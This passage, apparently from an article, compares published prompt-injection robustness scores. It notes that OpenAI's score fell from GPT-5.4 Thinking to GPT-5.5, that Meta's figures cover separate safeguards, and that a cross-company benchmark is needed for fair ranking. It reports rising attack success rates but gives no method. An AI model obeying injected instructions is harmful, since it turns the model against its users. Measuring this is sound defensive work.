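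OpenAI's score fell 3.5%, from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, the share that succeeded rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. Meta's figures measure how well its separate safeguards work, so they can't be used to compare its models with other companies' models.

None of these figures can be used to rank the four companies against one another, which would require running the same attacks on all their models under the same conditions. Anthropic's later results on the IPI benchmark, which include OpenAI's models, come closer to this.
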